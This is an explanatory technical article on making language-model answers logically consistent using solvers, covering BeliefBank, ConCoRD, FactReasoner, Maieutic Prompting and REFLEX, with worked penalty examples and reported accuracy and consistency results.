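Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank in 2021, and much of the later work on repairing model answers with a solver starts from it. They added an external memory to an unchanged language model, a version of Macaw based on T5-large and trained on about 400,000 questions and answers. Each time Macaw answered yes or no, the system stored the answer and Macaw's confidence in it. A solver could later correct the stored answer, but Macaw would still give the old one if asked again without context.

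To collect the rules, Kassner and colleagues chose 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", and took facts about them from ConceptNet. The facts covered six kinds of relation, including what a thing is, what it has and what it can do. Removing the incorrect facts by hand left 1,836 forward if-then rules. They added 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories, such as birds and fish, assuming that neighbouring categories in a hierarchy of nouns don't overlap. Each pair needed two rules, one for each direction. They also added the weaker backward rules, which penalize denying everything.

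The solver, Microsoft's Z3, weighed the rules against Macaw's raw confidences, which were multiplied by a single scaling factor to balance them against the rules. If the factor is very large, the solver never overturns an answer, and if it is close to zero, the solver follows the rules and almost ignores the model's answers. The researchers set one weight for all the forward and exclusion rules and another for all the backward rules by trying many combinations on 1,072 labelled facts about seven animals and plants. They set the scaling factor on the same facts, so the method needs some labelled data. They then tested the system on 12,525 other facts about 85 animals and plants.

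### Feeding earlier answers into new questions

BeliefBank can also use its memory before the model answers, a method called *feedback*. Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but it correctly answered no when the question came after its own earlier answer that swallows are not fish.

They tried two ways of choosing the three earlier answers to include in each prompt. One picked them at random from everything in memory about the same animal or plant. The other used the rules to find the stored answers that would clash most strongly with a yes or a no. If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, a "no" would clash with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so the system includes both.

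It's not obvious why a reminder should help, since the model already has the information in it. The researchers suggest that the reminder may direct the model to the relevant facts or settle an ambiguity. For instance, "swallow" can mean the bird or the action, and mentioning wings makes clear which is meant.

### What BeliefBank achieved

The researchers asked the questions in ten equal batches and measured the contents of the memory after each batch. They reported accuracy as *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true statements that get a "yes").

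| Method | F1, first batch | F1, all ten | Consistency, first batch | Consistency, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw's raw answers | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 72.5 |
| Feedback, random choice | 69.2 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, most relevant answers | 69.2 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 72.3 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 72.4 | 86.6 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

The solver raised F1 by 16.5 points and removed most of the contradictions. Adding feedback to the solver gained less than one further point.

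Accuracy and consistency didn't always rise together. Random feedback raised F1 by more than eight points without changing consistency. The solver's answers were slightly more consistent after the first batch than after the last, but far less accurate. When the memory holds few answers, the solver can remove a contradiction in many ways and has little evidence about which is right. As the memory fills, each suspect answer can be checked against more of the others.

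The answer key probably makes the solver look more accurate than it is. The researchers labelled by hand only the facts that didn't follow from other facts, and used the rules to infer the other labels. The solver then repaired Macaw's answers with those same rules. If a rule is false for some animal, the key and the repaired answers can both contain the mistake, and the F1 score won't count it as an error. The researchers call the labels "silver" instead of "gold" because the rules have exceptions.

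The size of the gain also depends on how good the initial answers were. Mitchell and colleagues later tested the same size of Macaw on a slightly different version of this data, using their own question wording. Its F1 was 83.1 before correction, and a solver with the hand-collected rules raised it to 86.2. The final score is almost the same as BeliefBank's, but the gain is 3.1 points instead of 16.5. Different question wording might therefore have prevented some of the errors that BeliefBank's solver corrected.

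### Why most of the flips were good ones

Most of Macaw's errors were wrong "yes" answers. It answered yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were right. It also answered yes to some very odd statements, such as that a poodle is a bathroom.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, report that only about 10% of the statements in this data are true. Out of 1,000 statements, Macaw would then accept 98 of the 100 true ones and about 83 of the 900 false ones, and still answer more than 91% of the questions correctly. The researchers use F1 because a model that said no to everything would be right 90% of the time but have an F1 of zero. When Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw on a limited set of facts in the ordinary way, it learned to call nearly everything false, and its F1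 on new animals and plants fell to 3%.

Rules about categories are good at exposing false "yes" answers. If a model correctly answers "yes" to nearly every true statement about poodles, its answers that a poodle is a dog, a mammal and an animal support one another. "A poodle is a plant" contradicts several of these answers and has little support of its own. The false answers, such as that a poodle is a plant or a bathroom, are also too unrelated to support one another. If Macaw had instead rejected many true statements, or if its false answers had supported one another, the solver would have had much less evidence of which answers were wrong.

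### The pine that was a vertebrate

The pine that Macaw called both a plant and a vertebrate shows how a solver can improve on picking the more confident of two answers. The paper doesn't give the confidences, so suppose that Macaw was slightly more confident in the wrong answer, with 0.95 for "vertebrate" and 0.9 for each of "plant" and "tree". Suppose too that breaking a forward or exclusion rule costs 0.8. These are the main options:

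| Option | Answers rejected | Rules broken | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject "vertebrate" | 0.95 | none | **0.95** |
| Keep everything | none | plants are not vertebrates, and the reverse (2 × 0.8) | 1.60 |
| Reject "plant" | 0.90 | trees are plants (0.8) | 1.70 |
| Reject "plant" and "tree" | 0.90 + 0.90 | none | 1.80 |

If we compared only the two conflicting answers, we would keep "vertebrate". But each additional answer that depends on a pine being a plant increases the penalty for rejecting "plant".

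### The rat that became a cat

The same adding up led the solver to overturn Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because many weak rules together outweighed it. An earlier draft of the paper, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), explains that the rule that cats are felines should have prevented this, since Macaw also answered that a rat is not a feline. But the penalty for breaking the rule was finite, so the solver could break it.

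Suppose that six weak rules point towards "cat" and breaking each one costs 0.3. Let the strong rule again cost 0.8, and let Macaw have confidence 0.95 in each of its two denials:

| Conclusion | What it breaks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A rat is not a cat | six weak rules (6 × 0.3) | 1.80 |
| A rat is a cat but not a feline | "not a cat" (0.95) and "cats are felines" (0.8) | **1.75** |
| A rat is a cat and a feline | "not a cat" and "not a feline" (2 × 0.95) | 1.90 |

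The result with the lowest total penalty overturns a correct answer and still breaks the rule about felines. With five weak rules instead of six, the penalty for keeping the correct answer would be 1.5, and the solver would keep it. Making the feline rule hard would also protect the answer with six weak rules, but a seventh would raise the penalty for keeping it to 2.1, and the solver would overturn it again.

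Weak rules like these should rarely count as separate evidence. Tails and fur often occur together because both are common in mammals, so an animal with a tail and fur is not much more likely to be a cat than one known only to have fur. The solver still adds the rules' weights as if they were independent. According to the draft, raising the weight of the feline rule or adding new rules could fix this case, but finding rules and weights that work in general was still an open problem. The researchers had already tuned the weights automatically, but the solver still labeled the rat a cat.

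### Early mistakes and early corrections

Feedback depends on the order of the questions. If the model answers an early question wrongly, the system may include that answer in later prompts, and the model tends to rely on it too heavily. Without context, Macaw answered that a poodle is a dog. When the prompt contained its earlier mistake, that a poodle is not a mammal, it answered that a poodle is not a dog, which is wrong but consistent with the earlier mistake.

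The system scored higher when its memory grew batch by batch (79.5 F1) than when it answered every question first and then answered each one again with feedback (74.5 F1). Waiting let it choose the most relevant reminders from the complete set, but those reminders were all raw answers, whereas the growing memory increasingly contained answers that feedback had already improved. Reminders about unrelated animals and plants made no significant difference.

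Good answers can spread in the same way. In a small test, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs in the memory after the first batch, six on average, and the system then ran as usual with the solver. The final F1 and consistency were each two points higher than the corrected answers alone would explain. Once the person has confirmed that a poodle is a mammal, the solver can use that fact against every later answer that conflicts with it. The researchers describe this result as preliminary, but it suggests that a little outside evidence helps most when it comes early and concerns an answer connected to many others.

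### Where the rules come from

BeliefBank measures contradictions against rules that people supplied, and Macaw may not have learned those rules. For example, a model might answer that a swallow is a bird and also that it is a fish. These answers contradict each other only when combined with the rule that nothing is both. If the model hasn't learned that rule, it is wrong about swallows and missing a fact about categories, but it isn't contradicting itself. To find out whether it is, the researchers would have to ask the model about the rules too.

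The collection also covers only the subjects that someone wrote rules for. Kassner and colleagues quote a real exchange in which a model said that oxygen is colourless, that its colour is blue, that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green. A list of facts about dogs and trees can't expose these contradictions. The researchers suggest using more general rules, such as the rule that a type of thing usually shares the properties of the broader type it belongs to. The system would then need to recognise when an ordinary sentence meets a rule's condition, and they propose using an entailment model to do this.

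## Can an entailment model supply the logical links between answers?

BeliefBank could find contradictions only in subjects for which someone had collected rules. Mitchell and colleagues removed this limit by having an entailment model judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection), passes these judgements to a weighted MaxSAT solver, as BeliefBank did with its rules. ConCoRD did better than the hand-collected rules in the one test that compared them, but a wrong judgement from the entailment model can make it reject a correct answer.

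### From questions to linked statements

ConCoRD starts with a *base model*, which answers the questions and gives a probability for each answer. ConCoRD takes one answer to each yes-or-no question, the two most likely answers to each question about an image, and the four most likely answers to each open question.

Entailment models learn from pairs of full sentences, so a small language model first turns each question and answer into a statement. "Is a pigeon a living thing?" and "yes" become "A pigeon is a living thing". This converter scored only 62.8% on its validation examples when the researchers compared its wording with reference sentences. Some mismatches were minor, such as "a competing paradigm" for "competing paradigms".

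The entailment model then takes the statements two at a time and outputs a label and a probability for each pair. ConCoRD treats two statements as equivalent if each implies the other.

In the BeliefBank test, ConCoRD compared only answers about the same animal or plant, so "birds have feet" was not among the statements. To link "a sparrow is a bird" to "a sparrow has feet", the entailment model must already have learned that birds have feet. If "sparrow" and "bird" were replaced with the made-up words "dax" and "wug", it would have no basis for the link. ConCoRD therefore adds a second model's factual knowledge to the first model's answers, which may be part of the reason it improves accuracy. It can still miss conflicts that involve three or more statements, unless the entailment model has learned the missing premise.

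### Scoring a set of answers

ConCoRD represents the problem as a *factor graph*, a network of statements that can each be true or false, with numbers called factors attached to them and to the links between them. The score of a set of answers is the product of all its factors:

- An accepted answer with probability p contributes p/(1 − p), and a rejected one contributes 1.
- A link that holds contributes 1, and a broken link with probability p contributes 1 − p.
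- If a question has several candidate answers, accepting exactly one contributes 1. Accepting none or more than one contributes 0, which rules that combination out.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a model that names Tbilisi as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose that for Afghanistan it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.55 and Kabul 0.45, and for Georgia it gives Tbilisi 0.9 and Batumi 0.1. The entailment model finds, with probability 0.9, that the two statements about Tbilisi contradict each other. There are four possible combinations:

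| Afghanistan | Georgia | Answer factors | Link factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.22 × 9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **Kabul** | **Tbilisi** | 0.82 × 9 | 1 | **7.4** |
| Tbilisi | Batumi | 1.22 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Kabul | Batumi | 0.82 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.09 |

The correct pair scores highest because the model assigned lower confidence to its answer for Afghanistan than to its answer for Georgia. If the model had given Tbilisi 0.9 for Afghanistan and 0.55 for Georgia, ConCoRD would have kept the wrong answer for Afghanistan and changed the answer for Georgia to Batumi.

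It may also leave the contradiction in place. When a question has two candidate answers, the formula exaggerates the model's preference. For Afghanistan, Tbilisi is only 1.22 times as probable as Kabul, but choosing it gives a score 1.49 times as high (1.22 / 0.82) before the link is considered. If the model gave Tbilisi a probability above about 0.76, the penalty for the broken link would be too small to change the answer.

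The solver averaged less than 20 milliseconds per question in every test, though in two of the three tests one batch was hard enough to need a time limit.

### How far to trust each model

The base model and the entailment model may not be equally reliable, so ConCoRD has a setting, β, that balances them. It raises every answer factor to the power β and every link factor to the power 1 − β. At β = 1 the original answers stay unchanged, and at β = 0 only the links count. In the Tbilisi example, ConCoRD makes the correction as long as β is below about 0.85. At 0.9 the contradictory pair scores 6.9 and the correct pair 6.0, so ConCoRD keeps Tbilisi as the capital of both countries.

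A second setting, λ, is the lowest probability at which ConCoRD keeps a link. With λ = 0.95, it would discard the contradiction, whose probability is 0.9, and again leave both answers unchanged.

ConCoRD needs no further training of the base model or the entailment model, but it still needs some labelled data, because Mitchell and colleagues chose both settings by trying many values on questions with known answers. For BeliefBank they used the same labelled facts that were used to set the weights of its rules, and for the image test they used 123,746 questions. The best β was about 0.75 to 0.8 for the two versions of Macaw, 0.21 and 0.40 for two image models, and around 0.1 for open questions, where each link was to a sentence known to be true.

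In tests with one of the image models, β mattered more than λ. Almost any λ worked with a suitable β, but for some values of β no λ worked well.

### Entailment correction

Suppose the base model gives "a penguin is a bird" a probability of 0.8. The entailment model gives a probability of 0.9 that this statement implies each of the following: a penguin has wings, has a beak, has feathers, lays eggs and can fly. The base model correctly gives the first four a high probability and the fifth a low one.

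Accepting that a penguin is a bird breaks the link to flying, so it scores 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Denying it scores 1, because an if-then link holds whenever its "if" part is false. The solver therefore labels the statement false. The four true consequences don't change this result, and adding more wouldn't either, because their links hold whether or not a penguin is a bird.

*Entailment correction* changes the link factor to prevent this. The factor is still 1 when both statements are true and 1 − p when the link is broken, but it becomes the square root of 1 − p when the "if" part is false. If a penguin is not a bird, each of the five links now contributes 0.316. Denying that it is a bird therefore scores 0.003, while accepting it still scores 0.4, so the solver keeps the correct answer.

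The correction can also make the solver accept a false belief. Suppose a model gives "a bat is a bird" a probability of only 0.3, and so correctly answers no. The entailment model again finds five consequences with probability 0.9. Three are true of bats (they have wings, can fly and are animals) and two are false (they have feathers and lay eggs). Without the correction, accepting "a bat is a bird" scores 0.004 and denying it scores 1. With the correction, the scores are 0.0043 and 0.0032, so the solver accepts that a bat is a bird, much as BeliefBank accepted that a rat is a cat. A contradiction with another answer, such as that a bat is a mammal, might still prevent this.

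On balance, the correction helped. It raised Macaw-3B's F1 from 88.6 to 93.1 and Macaw-Large's, the smaller version's, from 90.9 to 91.4. It also raised accuracy for three of the four combinations of image model and entailment model, but lowered it for the fourth from 81.0% to 80.4%.

### What the estimated links achieved

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on three kinds of question. The first were the BeliefBank questions about animals and plants. The second were groups of related questions about an image, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?", which they put to the image models LXMERT and ViLT. The third came from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, which they put to three sizes of the language model T5. The last column of the table shows the score for always choosing the best of the candidates:

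| Questions and model | Measure | Before | With ConCoRD | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, Macaw-Large | F1 | 83.1 | 91.4 | – |
| BeliefBank, Macaw-3B | F1 | 85.5 | 93.1 | – |
| Images, LXMERT | Accuracy | 65.6% | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| Images, ViLT | Accuracy | 78.4% | 80.4% | 88.2% |
| Natural Questions, T5-Small | Word-overlap F1 | 20.7 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Natural Questions, T5-Large | Word-overlap F1 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 39.3 |
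| Natural Questions, T5-3B | Word-overlap F1 | 33.2 | 35.1 | 42.3 |

For images, the last column shows the highest score possible when choosing between the model's top two answers. LXMERT's top two did not include the right answer in 17.6% of cases. Even when the right answer was available, ConCoRD often chose the wrong one. It gained 5 of the 16.8 points that a perfect choice would have added for LXMERT, and 2 of 9.8 for ViLT.

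In the Natural Questions test, ConCoRD received a sentence containing information about the answer, treated it as true and compared it with each of four candidate answers. For example, given a sentence saying that Melbourne was the initial capital after Australia's federation in 1901, it replaced Canberra with Melbourne. Yet the average gains were less than two points. The researchers suggest that these questions and sentences were harder for the entailment models than the simple statements in BeliefBank, and that the models' training may not have covered the knowledge they needed.

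In all three tests, for the models whose changes the researchers counted, nearly three in ten of the ConCoRD changes that affected the score lowered it. For LXMERT, ConCoRD corrected 576 wrong answers and made 238 correct answers wrong. That is a net gain of 338 correct answers on 6,751 questions, or five points.

They also ran ConCoRD with only one type of link:

| Model | Both types | Only contradictions | Only entailments |
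|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large (F1) | 91.4 | 89.2 | 82.7 |
| Macaw-3B (F1) | 93.1 | 86.5 | 91.7 |
| LXMERT (accuracy) | 70.6% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ViLT (accuracy) | 80.4% | 79.2% | 80.0% |

Most of the improvement for Macaw-Large came from contradictions, and entailments alone made it slightly worse. Entailments were more useful for Macaw-3B. For the image models, either type alone worked almost as well as both, which suggests that the two provided largely the same information. On Natural Questions, ConCoRD performed about the same whichever links it used.

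### Why did the hand-collected rules do worse?

On the BeliefBank questions, Mitchell and colleagues also gave the solver the hand-collected rules in place of the estimated links:

| Model and source of links | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large, estimated links | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Macaw-Large, hand-collected rules | 86.2 | 93.4 |
| Macaw-3B, estimated links | 93.1 | 94.7 |
| Macaw-3B, hand-collected rules | 90.5 | 93.6 |

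For Macaw-Large, the hand-collected rules gave slightly more consistent answers but an F1 that was 5.2 points lower. This is surprising because the consistency score counts violations of those same rules, and the rules also helped produce the answer key, which should have given them an advantage in F1 as well.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting links and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better than using links fixed in advance. One reason may be that fixed rules have exceptions. An entailment model is given a statement about a particular animal, so it can assign the link lower confidence when that animal is an exception. The model can also find links that nobody wrote down, which may be another reason. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

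The estimated links still captured much of the rules' content. ConCoRD corrected Macaw-Large's answers without using the rules, but the share of applicable rules that those answers satisfied rose from 83.5% to 92.0%.

### How ConCoRD goes wrong

The paper shows four failures from the image test. In the first, the right answer, "sheet", was not among the candidates. In the second, the converter produced a faulty statement, so the entailment model missed the links that could have changed "background" to "buildings". The third was only a scoring problem, because ConCoRD answered "sky" where the answer key had "in sky". In the fourth, the model was very confident in a wrong answer, and ConCoRD changed a correct answer to agree with it.

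A false link can do the same damage even when every answer is right. "Pretoria is a capital of South Africa" and "Cape Town is a capital of South Africa" are both true, because the executive sits in Pretoria and parliament in Cape Town. An entailment model may label them contradictory if it treats each country as having only one capital. ConCoRD would then treat them as it treated the two Tbilisi answers, and could reject whichever one the base model assigned lower confidence.

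Choosing a better entailment model is hard because none of the three that the researchers compared was best on every dataset. A version of RoBERTa reached an F1 of 93.1 on BeliefBank, against 89.2 for a version of ALBERT. On Natural Questions, ALBERT scored 35.1 and RoBERTa 34.4. Scores can differ much more in specialised fields. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, notes that entailment models trained on two standard collections of sentence pairs score above 90% on general tests, but one such model got only 66% on a test about statute law.

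### Language models as judges of the links

A larger language model can replace the entailment model. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) used a similar factor graph to check biographies written by ChatGPT against Wikipedia. It split each biography into about 31 short facts, about 20 of which human annotators had found to be supported. Each fact started with a probability of 0.5 and each Wikipedia passage with 0.99, and links between them raised or lowered these probabilities.

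Unlike ConCoRD, FactReasoner calculates a separate probability for each fact. In one example, one passage supports a fact with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which leaves the fact with a 32% chance of being true. When a third passage contradicts the second, the chance rises to 59%.

The researchers compared a small entailment model with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024. They first linked each fact only to the passages retrieved for it, and then to every passage retrieved for that biography:

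| Judge of the links | F1, own passages | F1, all passages |
|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | 66 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 83 |

Adding more links improved the results with Llama, the better judge, but worsened them with the small model. With the small model and all the passages, FactReasoner labelled an average of 16 facts per biography as contradicted, although only about 11 were unsupported, so it must have rejected about five true ones. In a separate test, the small model recognised contradictions fairly well but was poor at recognising support, so true facts may have lacked the links that would have kept them from being rejected. Llama also made errors. On history questions from an online forum, Marinescu and colleagues suspected that language models were marking passages as supportive when they weren't.

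Judging many statements at once is harder still. In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) wrote sets of 5 to 23 artificial statements whose links they knew in advance, and asked models to find all the links from a single prompt. For example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". When about a fifth of the pairs were linked, the best models, including o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When about three-quarters were linked, they scored only 0.6 to 0.7. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

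In real documents, a contradiction can be hard to tell from a mere difference. *Policy Central* (2026) tested eight judge models on 302 pairs of texts from police policies. Rewriting the prompt for Llama 3.3 70B raised the share of real conflicts it found from 65% to 81%, but only about 49% of the conflicts it reported were real. Better wording did not help with these false positives, because the difficulty was in deciding where to draw the line between categories.

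False alarms on this scale would cause trouble for ConCoRD if the judge also reported them with high confidence. Suppose the base model gives Tbilisi 0.65 and Kabul 0.35 for Afghanistan, and the judge reports a contradiction with probability 0.9. ConCoRD then changes the answer to Kabul. If contradictions reported at 0.9 are real only half the time, the penalty factor should be 0.5 instead of 0.1, and ConCoRD would keep Tbilisi. Kabul happens to be right here, but the same overconfidence would overturn correct answers when the contradiction is a false alarm, so the judge's probabilities need calibration as much as the base model's do.

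Some models fail to detect contradictions while doing another task. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models chains of logical steps, some of which contained an inconsistency. Five models trained to follow instructions missed every inconsistency, and two larger ones, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, missed nearly all. Larger reasoning models did better but were far from reliable. The models seemed to complete the chain without checking it, so they might do better if asked directly whether two statements conflict.

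Direct questions work well for plain factual contradictions, as QXR's results showed. But when He and colleagues asked models to repair a whole collection at once, the models deleted too many claims, even with step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and repeated sampling. The researchers suggest that a judge could give a probability of inconsistency instead of a yes or no, so that a program could ask again or abstain when the answer is uncertain.

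*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ordinary entailment model's judgements about sampled answers were consistent with each other. When the model found that A implies B and that B implies C, it also found that A implies C 97.0% of the time. Its judgements of contradiction were the same in either order 92.8% of the time. Consistency is easier to check than accuracy but doesn't establish it, since a model that called every pair of statements contradictory would score 100% on symmetry.

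The judge must also use the same meaning of "contradiction" as the solver. Brackin looked for misleading privacy policies, such as one that promises not to sell personal information but elsewhere describes giving it to advertising partners. Both statements can be literally true, so a solver that had to reject one might discard an accurate description of the company's practices. Brackin used an entailment model only to select suspicious pairs, and a majority vote of three language models decided the verdict. No human experts have checked these verdicts, so their accuracy is unknown.

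## Can a model's own explanations show which answer to reject?

ConCoRD can link "a sparrow is a bird" to "a sparrow has feet" only if its entailment model has learned that birds have feet. Asking the model that gave the answers to explain them is another way to get such missing statements. A solver can then look for the answer that best fits the explanations. One system that did this beat majority voting by 9 to 15 percentage points. Another removed most of the contradictions but hardly changed accuracy.

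### Explaining both answers

For *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), Jung, Welleck and colleagues first read GPT-3's explanations for its answers to 100 questions. Some didn't support the answer they came with, and GPT-3 rejected some of its own explanations when asked about them separately. It also answered "true" to both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero". A single explanation from such a model is weak evidence, so the researchers collected many and compared them. They named the method after Socrates' way of questioning people until they contradicted themselves.

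1. The program asks the model to complete "War cannot have a tie? True, because", and then the same question followed by "False, because". Arguing for both answers brings up explanations that the model would not have given for its preferred answer alone.
2. It asks the model whether each explanation is true, and whether the explanation's negation is true. An explanation has *logical integrity* if the model accepts one and rejects the other.
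3. A branch ends at an explanation that passes this check, whether the model accepted or rejected it. If an explanation fails, the program treats it as a new question and asks why it might be true and why it might be false.
4. At a maximum depth, which was two in the main experiments, the program removes the branches that still end in a failed explanation.
5. A weighted MaxSAT solver chooses the answer that fits best with what remains.

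The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses the condition in step 3. In the experiments, the program asked for three explanations of each answer. For each explanation that failed, it asked for two more, one for why it was true and one for why it was false, so a tree could contain at most 18 explanations.

### Captain Kirk and the Millennium Falcon

One of the paper's examples asks whether Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. The model answers "false" because Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. To make a small tree, suppose the model explains "true" by claiming that Kirk flies the Millennium Falcon, a *Star Wars* spaceship. The model accepts both this claim and its negation, so the program questions the model further. The model explains that the claim might be false because Han Solo flies the Falcon, and this explanation passes the check. Its explanation of why the claim might be true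 fails, so the program removes that explanation.

The solver needs two kinds of weight. The *belief* weight compares how readily the model accepts an explanation E and its negation:

belief(E) = (p(true | E) − p(true | not-E)) / (p(true | E) + p(true | not-E))

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for the *Star Trek* explanation and 0.1 for its negation, the weight is 0.8. The *consistency* weight measures how much more likely the model is to write an explanation after the answer it was meant to explain than after the opposite answer. It is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. If the *Star Trek* explanation is three times as likely after "False, because" as after "True, because", the weight is 3/4.

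With invented numbers for the rest, the solver receives five constraints:

| Constraint | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk is a character in *Star Trek* | belief | 0.80 |
| Han Solo flies the Falcon | belief | 0.90 |
| If Kirk is in *Star Trek*, he is not in *Star Wars* | consistency | 0.75 |
| If Kirk flies the Falcon, he is in *Star Wars* | consistency | 0.60 |
| If Han Solo flies the Falcon, Kirk does not | consistency | 0.70 |

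If Kirk isn't in *Star Wars* and doesn't fly the Falcon, all five constraints hold and their weights add up to 3.75. If he is in *Star Wars*, either the first or the third constraint fails, and the best possible total is 3.00. The solver therefore returns "false". The model's direct answer about *Star Wars* has no weight, so the result depends only on the explanations.

The integrity check detects when a model contradicts itself, but a model can also be consistently wrong. Suppose it had accepted "Kirk flies the Falcon" and rejected the negation, with a belief weight of 0.9 and a consistency weight of 0.8. The branch would have ended there, before the model generated the explanation about Han Solo. Answering "false" would then break a constraint worth 0.8, while answering "true" would break only one worth 0.75, so the solver would choose "true", which wrongly places Kirk in *Star Wars*.

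### What the second round of questions added

Jung and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three sets of true-or-false questions about common sense and facts. In these tests they replaced the consistency weights with the judgements of a separate entailment model, which could also link explanations in different branches. Each of these links had a weight of 1. For comparison, they took the majority vote of 20 answers that GPT-3 gave after reasoning step by step. The table shows accuracy on the development sets, the questions the researchers also used to choose their settings:

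| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| Majority vote (self-consistency) | 61.4% | 60.8% | 70.5% |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5% | 69.5% | 85.2% |

Choosing the settings on these questions didn't inflate the results much, since the method scored 75.0%, 68.3% and 85.3% on separate test questions.

The gain on Com2Sense came from questioning the explanations. Trees with one level reached 61.3%, about the same as majority voting, while trees with two levels reached 72.5%. A third level added nothing. The number of explanations also mattered. Two-level trees that began with one explanation for each answer reached only 62.4%. More than three per answer didn't help, which the researchers attribute to growing overlap between explanations.

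The entailment model mattered less, though accuracy still fell to 65.6% without it. When GPT-3 wrote its explanations without being told which answer to defend, accuracy was 68.4%.

Com2Sense pairs each statement with a similar one that has the opposite answer, much like "Barack Obama has daughters" and "Barack Obama has no daughter". On the test questions, maieutic prompting got 75.0% of the statements right, and both statements right in 68.7% of the pairs. It therefore got both wrong in about 19% of pairs and only one wrong in about 13%, so about three-quarters of its errors were in pairs where the two wrong answers were consistent with each other. UnifiedQA-3B, a model trained on labelled questions, got 71.3% of the statements right but both right in only 51.3% of the pairs, so most of its errors showed up as contradictions. Maieutic prompting left fewer errors, but a further search for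 contradictions would miss most of them.

Six language researchers also rated the explanations that the solver had accepted for 100 CSQA 2.0 questions, half of which it had answered wrongly. For the wrong answers, they judged 42% of the explanation sets entirely factual and 23% entirely helpful for reaching the *correct* answer. Jung and colleagues found that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer. Even so, a reader can check that every explanation is true and still accept an answer that is wrong according to the answer key.

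### Asking the model about the rules

Maieutic prompting infers the link between being in *Star Trek* and not being in *Star Wars* from how likely the model is to write the explanation, or takes it from another model. It never queries the model about whether the link holds. REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues built two years after BeliefBank, queries the model about the rules as well, so it avoids BeliefBank's problem of testing a model against rules it may never have learned.

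REFLEX builds a *belief graph*, a network of statements and rules, for each multiple-choice question. One question is whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle or makes it even colder. The program turns each option into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle", and prompts the model for premises that together imply it. For this statement, the premises are that heating ice makes it melt and that melting ice results in a puddle. The model also outputs whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the statement, with a confidence for each output.

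The program then prompts the model to explain each premise in turn, up to five levels deep. It also adds the negation of every statement, along with explanations for that negation. A soft constraint says that exactly one statement in each pair should be true. A hard constraint requires at least one answer option to be true, and a soft one discourages accepting more than one. Because all the options share one graph, which has about 350 statements on average, evidence for one option can count against another.

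The model accepted both premises about ice and agreed they implied that heating ice would leave a puddle, but it rejected that conclusion. The solver reversed the rejection, which gave the correct answer.

### Giving up a rule instead of a belief

Sometimes the mistake is in the rule that links the premises to the conclusion. The model behind REFLEX once generated an argument that some people don't mind not moving for an hour, that breathing is a kind of movement, and that some people therefore don't mind not breathing for an hour. REFLEX's solver can restore consistency by rejecting a premise, accepting the conclusion or discarding the rule, whichever has the lowest penalty.

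Kassner and colleagues calculate these penalties from the model's confidence c. The penalty is e^(9(c − 1)) for overturning a belief and 1.02 × e^(36(c − 1)) for breaking a rule. Both penalties fall quickly as confidence drops below 1. A belief held with confidence 0.99 has a penalty of 0.91, and one held with confidence 0.6 has a penalty of only 0.027, so it takes 34 of the weaker beliefs to outweigh the stronger one, compared with twelve when the penalties are log-odds.

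The formula for rules is even stricter. Suppose the model has confidence 0.98 and 0.97 in the two premises, 0.99 in its denial of the conclusion and 0.95 in the rule. The penalties are 0.84 and 0.76 for the premises, 0.91 for the denial and 0.17 for the rule, so the solver rejects the rule. If the model had confidence 0.999 in the rule, the penalty for breaking it would be 0.98, and the solver would keep it and reject the claim that breathing is a kind of movement.

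After the solver finishes, REFLEX removes every rule that conflicts with the final beliefs. The remaining graph contains no contradictions and shows how the whole system reached its answer, but not how the language model works internally.

### Consistency rose and accuracy did not

The researchers tested REFLEX on three sets of mostly scientific questions. They used Entailer, a model with 11 billion parameters trained to answer questions and explain its answers. The baseline was Entailer's most confident option.

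| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339) | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA (500) | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

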